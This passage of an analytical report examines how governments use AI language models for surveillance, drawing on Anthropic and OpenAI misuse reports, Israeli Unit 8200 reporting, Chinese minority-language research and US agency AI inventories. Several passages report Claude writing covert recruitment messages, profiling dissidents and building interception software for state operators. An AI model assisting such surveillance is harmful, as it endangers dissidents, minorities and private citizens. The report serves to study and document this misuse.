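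OpenAI began publishing misuse reports in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks of accounts by October 2025, according to that month's edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The fullest account of surveillance comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, a report of 154 pages according to Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026). One part covers surveillance operations that Anthropic stopped between January and July 2026. The users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus and did not have the company's most powerful models.

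### What a company can see

An AI company has the user's requests, uploaded files and the model's answers. It also knows when the user works, and its investigators can search the web for matching posts. It cannot follow an answer after the user copies it elsewhere, and it learns about the user's other software only if the user mentions it.

Much of the attribution depends on users carelessly revealing who they work for. One user in China told Claude that they were an information security officer for the state. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide who they were, but repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation. Because the evidence varies, Anthropic has high confidence that two Iranian units belonged to the country's paramilitary and domestic security forces, but only medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran one of the Chinese monitoring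 operations.

Outsiders can seldom check these conclusions. One exception involves an account that Anthropic banned in June 2026. Its user was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, politics and social group. Anthropic traced the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T brochure it had found in leaked Colombian military files, and the product in it closely resembled what Anthropic saw. The platform was still a pilot. It produced briefings in formal Arabic, so an Arabic-speaking customer could have followed what Persian speakers were writing without employing anyone who knew Persian.

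### A recruiter without Arabic

The case most relevant to the translator shortage took place in Syria. Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from western China, had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that the Chinese government calls terrorist. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to those units, and offered to pay them for information. Over several days, Claude wrote the messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they came in.

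Claude also did part of an analyst's job. The operator had used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these into Chinese-language records, including profiles of people who might be easier to recruit because of debt, separation from their families or disillusionment. The operator was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. Only the Chinese security services could put pressure on those relatives, which is a reason to think that the operator worked for or with the services. Anthropic also concluded, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor rather than a state security officer.

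The operator could not judge the Arabic, so Claude also played an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the messages for dialect and military vocabulary. In the tests of search and sorting, models were unreliable at checking their own or each other's work. But a conversation provides a check that a wiretap does not, because a Syrian who finds a message odd can ask what it means or stop replying. Anthropic calls the outreach credible and does not report that anybody accepted the money.

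China could presumably have found an Arabic speaker for a job of this kind, but using Claude spared the operator from having to find, vet and pay one. The FBI took more than a year to hire each linguist after 2001. Claude also had to pass as a participant in the conversation, whereas the FBI's linguists only listened to calls.

Fifteen months earlier, the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* had described a similar but cruder attempt. A small group, probably in China, posed as journalists and consultants based in Europe and Turkey. It used ChatGPT to translate messages from Chinese into English, including an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy and offers to buy classified documents. OpenAI could link only nine X accounts and one website to the group. The English version of the website had a menu item in Chinese. Few of the people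 the group approached seem to have answered.

Another group used ChatGPT to read screenshots of English documents, some of them announcements of protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025). Chinese agencies have enough people who read English, so in these two cases the model mostly saved time. The Syrian operation is the only surveillance case in which the company states that the user did not know the language.

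Misuse reports probably undercount plain translation more than any other use that matters for the translator bottleneck. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI puts translation in a "gray zone" of requests that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. An officer who pasted in an intercepted message and asked for it in English would look much like a tourist or a student. The users whom companies caught had usually asked for more than translation, such as a dossier.

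### Dossiers and daily briefings

In most of the surveillance cases, the model did an analyst's work, often along with some translation. One group of accounts used Claude to compile files on religious figures, including Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in Chinese-language templates with fields for each person's scandals and anything officials could use as leverage. Some of the people were private citizens, and one taught at a college with ties to Falun Gong.

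The most striking claim about labour also comes from this case. In the summary of trends that opens the surveillance part, Anthropic states that a Chinese unit that once had many teams of analysts has shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* repeated the claim. The case description mentions one operator who ran what was "likely" a collection desk and did the work of a team, but it gives no earlier staff numbers or monthly total. Anthropic may have unpublished evidence, but the published details support only the weaker claim that one person with Claude did work that would normally take several.

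Three other Chinese operations did "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor opinion inside China, query a government surveillance database and send its supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A police academy student obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive interviews or watching their movements. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual so the rest of the bureau could do the same. It also asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

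The police who watched their own citizens knew the language but, like the Stasi, had too few people to read what they collected. The bureau that followed exiles also faced a language barrier, since its subjects published in several countries.

None of these operations required much reading, and one employee could have handled some of them. A contractor who wrote political briefings for Chinese officials had Claude process between 15 and a little over 30 foreign news articles a day, scoring each for political sensitivity. If the articles averaged 800 words, a person who knew the languages could read 30 of them in under two hours. Using Claude saved the contractor the cost of hiring that person and the time needed to translate the articles and write them up in official style. By comparison, the estimate for listening to a whole country was more than a million hours of speech a day.

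The most material comes from Iran, where two units associated with the security forces used a total of 16 accounts. One unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and named 39 accounts belonging to Iranian opposition figures and members of the diaspora. (In its summary, Anthropic rounds the tweets up to "hundreds of thousands" of posts.) At ten seconds a tweet, a person would need about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks, to read them all. But the unit used social-network analysis, which maps who interacts with whom, and older software could do much of that without understanding the text. The Iranians also asked Claude to judge which posts expressed opposition, which did require reading them.

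The same organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, or about 17 a day. Anthropic does not report how many of these profiles involved Claude. The organisation had seven departments and offices across the provinces, and could have compiled that many without a language model.

Groups other than governments also compile such files. Anthropic banned accounts whose users it connected to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. At least four of the users worked for the media outlets of the group's political wing. The users had Claude analyse about 52,000 archived messages and write psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. They also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, occupation and likely arrest history. They already knew Persian well, and wanted the files to make their propaganda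 more persuasive.

### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

In Mali, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude in place of software engineers to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises speakers who change SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. An officer can enter any phone number and receive an intelligence dossier on its owner.

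According to Anthropic, a language model on the intelligence service's own computers, not Claude, writes those dossiers. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the platform that produces them, although Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved. Because the platform needs nothing from Anthropic to run, the company's ban stopped the consultant's work on it but not its deployment.

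Of these cases, Lakana 360 most closely resembles the NSA's bulk collection in the Bahamas, and it belongs to Mali, one of the world's poorer states. Anthropic describes how the platform captures calls and recognises voices, but gives no evidence that it can transcribe or translate the calls. Most conversations in Mali are in Bambara or another low-resource language, so it is unclear whether the state can understand what it collects. The dossiers may rest mainly on text messages, call records and state registries. Voice recognition and call records reveal who spoke to whom, even to someone who doesn't know the language.

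A shortage of engineers also limits surveillance differently from a shortage of linguists, because an agency needs linguists for every new day of calls but needs most of its engineers only until the system works. Governments without their own engineers could already buy interception systems abroad, so Claude may have reduced Mali's need for a foreign supplier more than its need for a large staff. But a foreign supplier can lose its export licence, while a consultant with a Claude subscription can't be cut off that way once the software is finished.

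The Iranian units also used Claude to build software. One built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users. The other built a new interface for Arman, a central system that stores each subject's identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, with a section for action. Another account linked to Iran designed parts of a platform that combines number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Claude refused the units' explicit requests to profile people but fulfilled many of their requests for code.

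### Plans, proposals and sales pitches

Most of the surveillance cases OpenAI has reported involve work done before the monitoring itself. Users wanted documents about monitoring systems, and OpenAI saw no sign that they used its models to do the monitoring.

In the February 2025 case that included the protest screenshots, users had ChatGPT polish sales pitches for a tool meant to find calls for demonstrations on social media and pass them to the Chinese authorities. The pitches claimed that the tool's findings had gone to embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of this. One user also asked ChatGPT to correct the tool's code, which named Meta's open-weight model Llama as the software that would read the posts.

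OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two more such requests. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would look for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI does not know whether anyone built either system. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that users writing in the vocabulary of Chinese public security had asked for a concept for software to watch "key persons" online. They received about 500 words of general advice on storing data and none on collecting it (*“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign*, 2026).

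A few users asked ChatGPT to investigate particular people. One wanted to know who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another wanted to know who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which did not answer either question.

These cases are weak evidence about surveillance capacity, because proposals may lead to nothing and salesmen exaggerate. They do show what officials want, or what contractors think officials will pay for. In 2025 OpenAI concluded that its cases involved individuals using ChatGPT at work, not institutions that had adopted it, and called the result a "limited snapshot". The bureau manual and the daily briefings in Anthropic's cases a year later look more institutional. This difference does not establish a trend, because the two companies sell different products and choose their cases separately, and OpenAI's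 case from June 2026 was still a request for a concept.

| Operation | Jobs the model did | What the company knows about the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches to people in Syria | Translator, analyst | Conversations took place; no report of a recruit | Anthropic |
| Files on religious figures | Translator, analyst | Dossiers completed; use unknown | Anthropic |
| Chinese "stability maintenance" | Analyst | Ten citizens named for "control"; their fate unknown | Anthropic |
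| Iranian security units | Analyst, engineer | 39 accounts named; browser extension in use | Anthropic |
| Lakana 360, Mali | Engineer | Platform deployed | Anthropic |
| Messages from fake consultants | Translator | Few replies | OpenAI |
| Tool for finding protests | Salesman, engineer | Unknown whether anyone used it | OpenAI |
| Warning system for Uyghur travel | Author of a proposal | Unknown whether anyone built it | OpenAI |

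### Three hundred operators in one province

The strongest evidence that AI has not replaced whole teams also comes from OpenAI. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for campaigns to discredit, harass and silence critics at home and abroad. According to one report, the user's own province had 300 operators, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

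The user said the teams already used AI systematically for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly with open-weight models on local computers. They still needed hundreds of people, partly because much of the work went beyond reading. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives and photographed the posters to circulate online. Police arrested and interrogated a young woman they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States. Software that does the reading can supply such teams with more names, but people still have to carry out tasks like putting up posters.

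A unit that reports to its superiors has reason to inflate its activity, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot prove or disprove all the claims. Some claims match events that outsiders recorded. The user described spreading a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. The operations were often ineffective by the user's own account. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments.

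The figure of 300 operators is consistent with Anthropic's account of the religious-affairs desk, because compiling files and harassing people are different jobs. In October 2025, OpenAI had already found that the users it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods.

### Cheaper surveillance of the same people

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases mostly support this view, since Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong, Hong Kong democrats and the Iranian opposition were all targets long before LLMs. One Iran-linked operator started from an existing list of names and used Claude to add detail on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

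However, the companies' evidence is probably skewed toward people whom governments already pursued, because surveillance of new kinds of target is harder to spot. An investigator who finds a file on a Falun Gong teacher immediately recognizes it as surveillance, but a file on somebody whom no government has pursued before looks like journalism or a background check.

Even if Klein is right about the groups, the number of people under surveillance within each group can still grow. Suppose an office has 10,000 hours a year to spend on one religious movement, and each file takes 20 hours. It can cover 500 people and will choose the leaders. If a model cuts the work to two hours per file, the office can cover 5,000 people, most of them ordinary members who were once too unimportant to watch. The desk that kept files on cardinals also kept files on private citizens, which may be an early sign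 of this, though nobody knows how many private citizens it watched before it had Claude.

Lower costs may also change who carries out surveillance. Anthropic's cases include a police student, a city's cyber police and a lone consultant. In Mali, the service collects data from every SIM card and picks its targets afterwards. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department report that the Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. Those services can now look up the past contacts of anyone they decide to target.

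### What the companies leave out

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Neither company publishes how many accounts it examined or how many comparable users it may have missed. The reports therefore show that certain uses have occurred, but not how common they are or whether they are growing.

The reports also don't compare this work with the same work done without AI. Measuring how much labour Claude saved the religious-affairs desk would require knowing how many files its staff produced before, and how good those files were. Anthropic does not report whether the dossiers were accurate. The model could have filled in the template with an invented scandal about a cardinal, and the operator might never have noticed.

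There is even less evidence of harm, because it would be in police stations and prisons that the companies cannot see into. Anthropic can report that Claude's output named ten citizens for control, but not whether the police summoned any of them.

The choice of countries also reflects the companies' position. OpenAI presents its reports as a defence of "democratic AI", a phrase it also used in proposals to the US government. It devoted its 2025 chapter on authoritarian abuse to China. Neither company's reports include Western intelligence agencies in their surveillance cases. If an agency buys access under a contract, its work would appear in a misuse report only if it broke the terms.

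These reports also miss states that run their own models, because the companies cannot monitor that use. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's restrictions became too much trouble. OpenAI learned that police teams in one Chinese province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines only because someone there asked ChatGPT to polish the monthly report.

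## Investigations of states building their own language systems

Public knowledge of the language systems that states run themselves comes from journalists with sources inside the security services, leaked files, and published government documents such as research grants, calls for bids and lists of AI tools. The fullest accounts concern China, Israel and the United States, which faced different language problems. China's censorship software processed Uyghur and Tibetan poorly. Israeli intelligence had recorded enormous amounts of spoken Arabic that ordinary language models could not interpret. American immigration officers and investigators deal with people and messages in dozens of languages.

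### Languages too small for the Chinese market

Chinese censors use LLMs to filter posts in Chinese. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, found in *The Party's AI* (2025) that large commercial models, including DeepSeek, are poor at the languages of China's minorities. ASPI attributes this to the small market. By the government's figures, about 12 million Uyghurs, 1.7 million Koreans and 6 million each of Tibetans and Mongolians live in China, together less than 2 per cent of the population. Some of them cannot speak or read their own language, partly because the state has cut back teaching in it. Companies have little to gain from serving those who can, so posts in these languages get past filters that would catch similar posts in Chinese. Weak software has similarly shielded critics who write in Azerbaijani.

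Unlike the FBI, which was short of Pashto speakers, China has millions of people who speak the languages it wants to monitor. Censorship firms keep hiring reviewers who know languages other than Chinese, and ASPI concludes that AI has not replaced human censors. Software handles the volume, while people make the political judgements and train the models. But most people who can read Uyghur are Uyghurs, whom the government distrusts as a group, so officials may want software partly to avoid relying on them.

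### What China has researched, bought and put to use

Most of the evidence on surveillance in minority languages concerns research. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory for "Ethnic Language Intelligent Analysis and Security Governance" at Minzu University in Beijing. The laboratory builds LLMs in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and one of its main subjects is using them to analyse public opinion among minorities. On its website it warns that people "with ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity. Its researchers describe collecting posts, grouping them by topic and judging the feelings expressed in text, pictures, emoticons and video. They intend to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow trends, warn officials early and help them decide what to do.

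A second centre at the university has received state money for a system to monitor minority opinion, and for tracking topics discussed in both Tibetan and Chinese or in both Mongolian and Chinese. This kind of tracking could let an official who reads only Chinese take a topic in Chinese and find what Tibetans are writing about it. IARPA's MATERIAL programme aimed to do much the same with English queries.

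There is less evidence of purchases. In September 2025 the Tibet branch of the phone company China Mobile asked for bids to move a Tibetan LLM onto servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. This implies that a Tibetan model already existed, but a phone company could use it for customer service rather than surveillance. Three months earlier, the authorities in Lhasa had announced a project to develop Tibetan-language LLMs in support of the city's development and "long-term stability". The phrase resembles the Chinese police term "stability maintenance", but it does not show that the project includes a surveillance system.

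The systems that ASPI describes as already available have ordinary purposes. A state translation bureau developed speech recognition and translation software for seven minority languages in 2019 and 2020. A laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a Uyghur translation app for schools and universities in 2021. In 2025 DeepSeek launched a government service platform for the border city of Khorgos that can answer in Uyghur and Kazakh, which suggests that commercial models were improving in at least some of these languages. Police could use such tools to read messages, but ASPI describes no case in which they used these. The Minzu laboratory's monitoring platform was still at the planning stage.

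ASPI's own summary in The Strategist, *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), makes the stronger claim that the government supports LLMs for minority languages for the "explicit purpose" of monitoring and controlling what people say online. The Minzu laboratory's website supports this claim for the laboratory, but the translation software had no such stated purpose, and the Lhasa project only hinted at one.

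The latest event in ASPI's account of these languages is the September 2025 tender. Anthropic reported that in 2026 a Chinese desk that kept files on Tibetan Buddhist organisations was using Claude. If Chinese models had been as good and convenient for that work, the desk would have had little reason to risk using an American one.

### The same software beyond China's borders

The Minzu laboratory also aims to serve the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and construction abroad. It describes a single platform for both China's minority regions and the countries in the initiative. Languages from the minority regions are also spoken in other countries. Almost 2 million people speak Kazakh in China and 13 million in Kazakhstan, and more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey.

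A 2022 white paper by the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence counts 53 official languages in Belt and Road countries and calls the language barrier a major constraint on counterterrorism, "maintaining stability", intelligence and the analysis of public opinion. Kevin Zhang, a researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology who had worked on minority-language monitoring for the crackdown in Xinjiang, said in 2021 that in future such systems would mainly provide intelligence in many languages, including Uyghur, Tibetan, Cantonese, Hindi, Burmese and Indonesian.

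For exiles, the overlap between domestic and foreign monitoring matters more than the number of languages a state can monitor. A home state can usually read what its exiles write, but China's central agencies could not easily read Uyghur without Uyghur staff. A model built to read posts in Xinjiang could also read posts by Uyghurs in Istanbul with little extra work.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

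Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. In March 2025 the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian revealed that the unit was training an LLM on Palestinians' intercepted conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had described the project in a little-noticed public lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024, presenting himself as its head.

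The unit first tried to use an existing model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the army set up a team to explore the technology, and Sayedoff recalled its hope that AI agents would "replace all intelligence officers". OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or to let the model run inside the unit's offline system, though the army later used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Existing models also handled only standard Arabic, not the dialects Palestinians speak on the phone.

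The army's solution was to train a model on what it had intercepted. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. If all of it were speech at 150 words a minute, it would last about 11 million hours. By comparison, the organisers of the 2026 speech translation contest could offer 180 hours of Bemba. A security source said that even calls with no intelligence value, such as somebody phoning to say that they were waiting outside the school, were "gold" for training.

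This gives bulk collection a second use. An agency that records far more than its linguists can hear may be able to use the unheard recordings to build speech-recognition software. States without such an archive would have to pay for data, as the company EchoNova does for its Arabic recogniser. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that people who were not suspected of anything were supplying data for a tool that might later be used to identify them as suspects.

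According to +972 Magazine's sources, the model was meant to go through surveillance material quickly and answer questions about particular people. Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists. Ori Goshen, a founder of the company, said that such a chatbot could tell an officer whether two people had ever met. An intelligence source said that it would also make it possible to track human rights activists and Palestinian construction in the West Bank.

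The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had gone into use. The following month The New York Times described an Arabic chatbot that Unit 8200 already used. According to Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarises that report, analysts used it to study reactions in Arabic-speaking countries after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in September 2024. It sometimes missed modern slang or showed pictures of pipes instead of weapons. Officers who specialised in dialects had to refine it, but it still made research much faster.

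The two reports probably describe the same model or versions of it, since both mention reservists from Google, Microsoft and Meta. But Ynetnews emphasizes that the developers lacked Arabic text and that much of what they had was formal, while +972's sources describe an abundance of intercepted speech. The chatbot that missed slang may have been an early version trained on less of that speech.

### Hebrew text for commanders who know no Arabic

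Smaller models that the unit already used matter more for the translator shortage than the chatbot. +972 Magazine reports that these models transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew, classify it and make it searchable. Commanders in the West Bank can read the results without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres. The commanders choose people to arrest from lists that keep growing in every town and village. Two sources said the models pick out Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers, and one described a model that looks for words that suggest "troublemaking".

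This is the most direct public account of a state removing linguists from the process that leads from an intercepted call to an arrest. It relies on anonymous sources, but the army did not dispute the details. Its spokesperson declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals use such tools in a "rigorous process" that ensures accuracy.

Goshen warned that language models often give answers that make no sense, and Campbell called them "guessing machines" that users tend to trust too much. Former American and British officials told the reporters that Israel takes greater risks than their own countries when it uses AI in intelligence analysis. Lavender, an earlier army program, marked Palestinians as suspected militants by looking for characteristics it associated with militants. The army knew that about a tenth of the program's results were wrong, and sources said that human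 approval of the resulting strikes was a "rubber stamp".

But sources with experience of the West Bank thought that accuracy mattered less there than the number of arrests. The army can hold a Palestinian for six months at a time, without charge or trial and on secret evidence, and several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough. One recalled that a division commander might want 100 arrests a month. Under these conditions a bad translation is unlikely to come to light, because nobody has to defend it in open court.

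The dispute resumed in September 2026, when the documentary *NAZA* opened at the Venice film festival. According to Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026), 24 Israeli military and intelligence figures, their identities hidden, describe on camera how the army combined mass surveillance of Gaza with AI to choose people to kill. The film adds witnesses but is not independent of the earlier reporting, because one of its two directors, Yuval Abraham, also reported +972's investigations.

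Israeli security officials rejected the film's account. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *The Technology at the Centre of the NAZA Storm*, a Hebrew article for Ynet, that the army had not received the film for comment. The officials confirmed that the army uses algorithms to incriminate targets, but said that at least two people are involved before any strike. An intelligence officer must approve the target, followed by a commander in the operations directorate. The officials did not explain whether those people read the original Arabic. If both approve a Hebrew summary that software wrote, nobody has checked the translation.

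### A million calls an hour

Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people, whom it defined as suspects. After its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021, the unit began storing the calls of millions of Palestinians in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The investigation drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents.

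Several sources gave the goal as "a million calls an hour". If the average call lasted three minutes and the rate held all day, the unit would store 1.2 million hours of audio daily, as much as the FBI left unheard in six years. That rate would mean more than four calls a day for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, including children, so the figure may describe a peak or an ambition. The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may belong to other units.

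Storing this much speech probably costs more than translating it. At about three cents an hour for direct translation from audio, software could translate 200 million hours into Hebrew for about $6 million, though dialect and poor lines would cause errors. In 2023, Microsoft expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from the unit over five years.

Sariel wanted the archive because of a wave of stabbings and car attacks in 2015, many of them by teenagers unknown to the security services. An officer who served under him summed up his answer as "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit built a program called "noisy message" that collected Palestinians' text messages and rated how dangerous each one was. Several sources insisted that the wider project had saved Israeli lives, and one officer cited the system picking up someone who said they wanted to become a martyr. The report does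 not give the number of attacks prevented or people wrongly flagged, and both are needed to judge a search for such rare targets.

Sources also described starting with a person and searching the archive for grounds to arrest them. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest somebody and lacked a good enough reason, it looked for one in the archive, and that "almost no one" was clean. This avoids the problem of false alarms, because the army has already chosen the person. The software only has to find something that sounds bad in that person's calls, and with years of calls to search it will usually succeed.

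Microsoft said that it had not known about the surveillance of civilians or the storage of their calls. The army first said that it works with companies under legally supervised agreements, and later that Microsoft had not stored or processed data for it. The later statement is hard to reconcile with the leaked documents, or with Microsoft's decision to end the unit's use of some of its services. The documents are good evidence that the calls were stored, but the evidence of what officers did with them comes only from the sources.

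### Why Israel is training more linguists

The head of the Intelligence Corps' language school, identified only as Lieutenant Colonel H., holds that technology cannot replace human linguists and said that the army would enlist more of them, according to Ynetnews' *'Machines can't replace people'*. This seems to contradict the reports about Unit 8200. The school has about 80 teachers and trains recruits in the Arabic of Syria, Lebanon, Iraq, the Palestinians and the Bedouin. It recently added Yemeni Arabic, which the Houthis speak. About 100 recruits were learning Farsi. Pre-service courses last 25 weeks, and teachers sometimes use calls that the army has just intercepted.

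The rest of military intelligence has acted on the same view. Its head, Shlomi Binder, ordered every member of the directorate to study Islam, and half of them to study Arabic, by the end of 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported. The order covers people in technical jobs that did not previously involve Arabic, according to JNS's *IDF overhauls Arabic Islamic training after Oct 7 failures*. The Japan Times described a plan to rely less on technology and more on people who know the dialects. Retraining a whole directorate is expensive, so it is better evidence of the army's opinion than an interview.

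Both accounts can be true because they describe different jobs. Israel has recorded Palestinian speech for decades and has linguists to correct the software, and a rough translation is enough to fill a list of people to arrest. The Houthis are a newer target, and NDTV's *Why Israel Has Made It Mandatory For Military To Study Islam* reports that intelligence staff had difficulty deciphering their communications. An agency can neither train a good model nor check its output if it has few recordings in a dialect and few people who know it.

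Hamas's attack of October 2023 also came from a territory whose entire telecoms network Israel monitors. The army has based its reforms on the view that it failed to understand Arabic speakers, a problem that more translation would not have solved. Nobody has published how many linguists worked on Palestinian calls before and after the new tools arrived, so the school could be growing while people listen to a smaller share of those calls.

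### What American agencies list

American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration enforcement agency ICE and the border agency CBP, listed 238 uses for 2025, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

ICE's system for handling tips from the public is the clearest example of triage by LLM. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists it as deployed. The model adds a short summary to each tip submitted online so that analysts know roughly what it is about before reading it, and the system helps staff find urgent tips faster. FedScoop reports that it uses Palantir's technology and commercially available LLMs not trained on the agency's own data. The system can also translate tips, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance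 Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*.

DHS rated this use "not high-impact". The White House budget office defines a use as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rating makes sense as long as an analyst reads each tip before anyone acts on it. But an analyst who doesn't know the language of a tip can read only the machine's version, and a tip that the model fails to mark as urgent may wait a long time.

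Other tools translate more directly. ICE's "Real-Time Language Translation Services", which it developed with Microsoft Azure, went into use in June 2025, according to FedScoop. GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* found that the agency's 2026 budget included $1.4 million of new money for AI in ICE's mobile translation app. That would pay 14 linguists $100,000 each for a year. Both tools appear to stand in for interpreters when officers talk to somebody, rather than for linguists who listen to wiretaps.

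CBP uses a tool called Babel to collect travellers' social media posts and translate them, according to Immigration Impact. ICE investigators have another tool for finding leads in large volumes of email, video and audio. These come closer to intelligence work, but officers start from particular travellers or investigations. Nothing in the DHS list resembles Unit 8200's archive.

The FBI's AI uses rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025 and include transcription and summarisation, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The FBI would need these tools to work through the kind of backlog that its auditors measured. It is unknown whether the FBI uses them on intelligence wiretaps, and the Justice Department acknowledged withholding some information from its inventory of AI uses.

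The inventories omit most of the information needed to answer the question about intelligence agencies. DHS (2025) lists only non-sensitive uses. +972 Magazine noted in passing that the CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT to analyse open sources. NSA officials have spoken of their hopes for AI. There is no public American equivalent of Sayedoff's lecture.

Published entries can also lose information. FedScoop found that an update to the inventory had removed all the risk-management information about one high-impact tool. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* calculated that only 16 per cent of DHS's contracted-out uses in the 2024 list included information about model performance. Without error rates, nobody outside the agencies can tell how often officers read mistranslated tips or posts.

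DHS buys most of its tools. By New America's count, it developed only 5 per cent of its 2024 uses entirely in-house. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Sam Biddle, who reports on surveillance technology, argued that a contractor in Virginia can now buy capabilities that people used to associate with the NSA or the CIA. A small immigration office can therefore have machine translation without the money or the archive that Unit 8200 needed.

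### How much grants, tenders and leaks can prove

A grant text is good evidence of what a state wants and whom it pays to try, but poor evidence of results, because researchers write what their funders want to read. A laboratory with "security governance" in its name has good reason to promise better control of public opinion. The Minzu laboratory's website might describe its platform the same way even if the platform never worked.

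A tender is better evidence of demand, because the buyer has a budget and a specific job in mind. The buyer may still cancel the contract or receive something that does not work. The notice may also not reveal what the system is for, as with China Mobile's request for help with a Tibetan model. An entry in an American agency's inventory is stronger evidence because the agency itself states that a tool is in use, but the agency also decides how to describe the tool and what to leave out.

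Unlike grants and tenders, leaks and insiders can show what officers do with a system, but not how typical that use is. People who talk to journalists often object to what they saw, and Israeli officers who thought that the translations worked well and saved lives may have had less reason to come forward. The evidence for Unit 8200's model is strong because Sayedoff described the project in public, sources confirmed it, and The New York Times reported on a chatbot in use. Only the sources support the claim that commanders read machine translations and then order arrests.

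The same differences distort any comparison between countries. Israel looks furthest ahead partly because its reservists return to civilian jobs and some talk to reporters. A police officer in Xinjiang who talked to reporters would probably go to prison, and an NSA employee could too.

### Language gaps and linguists compared

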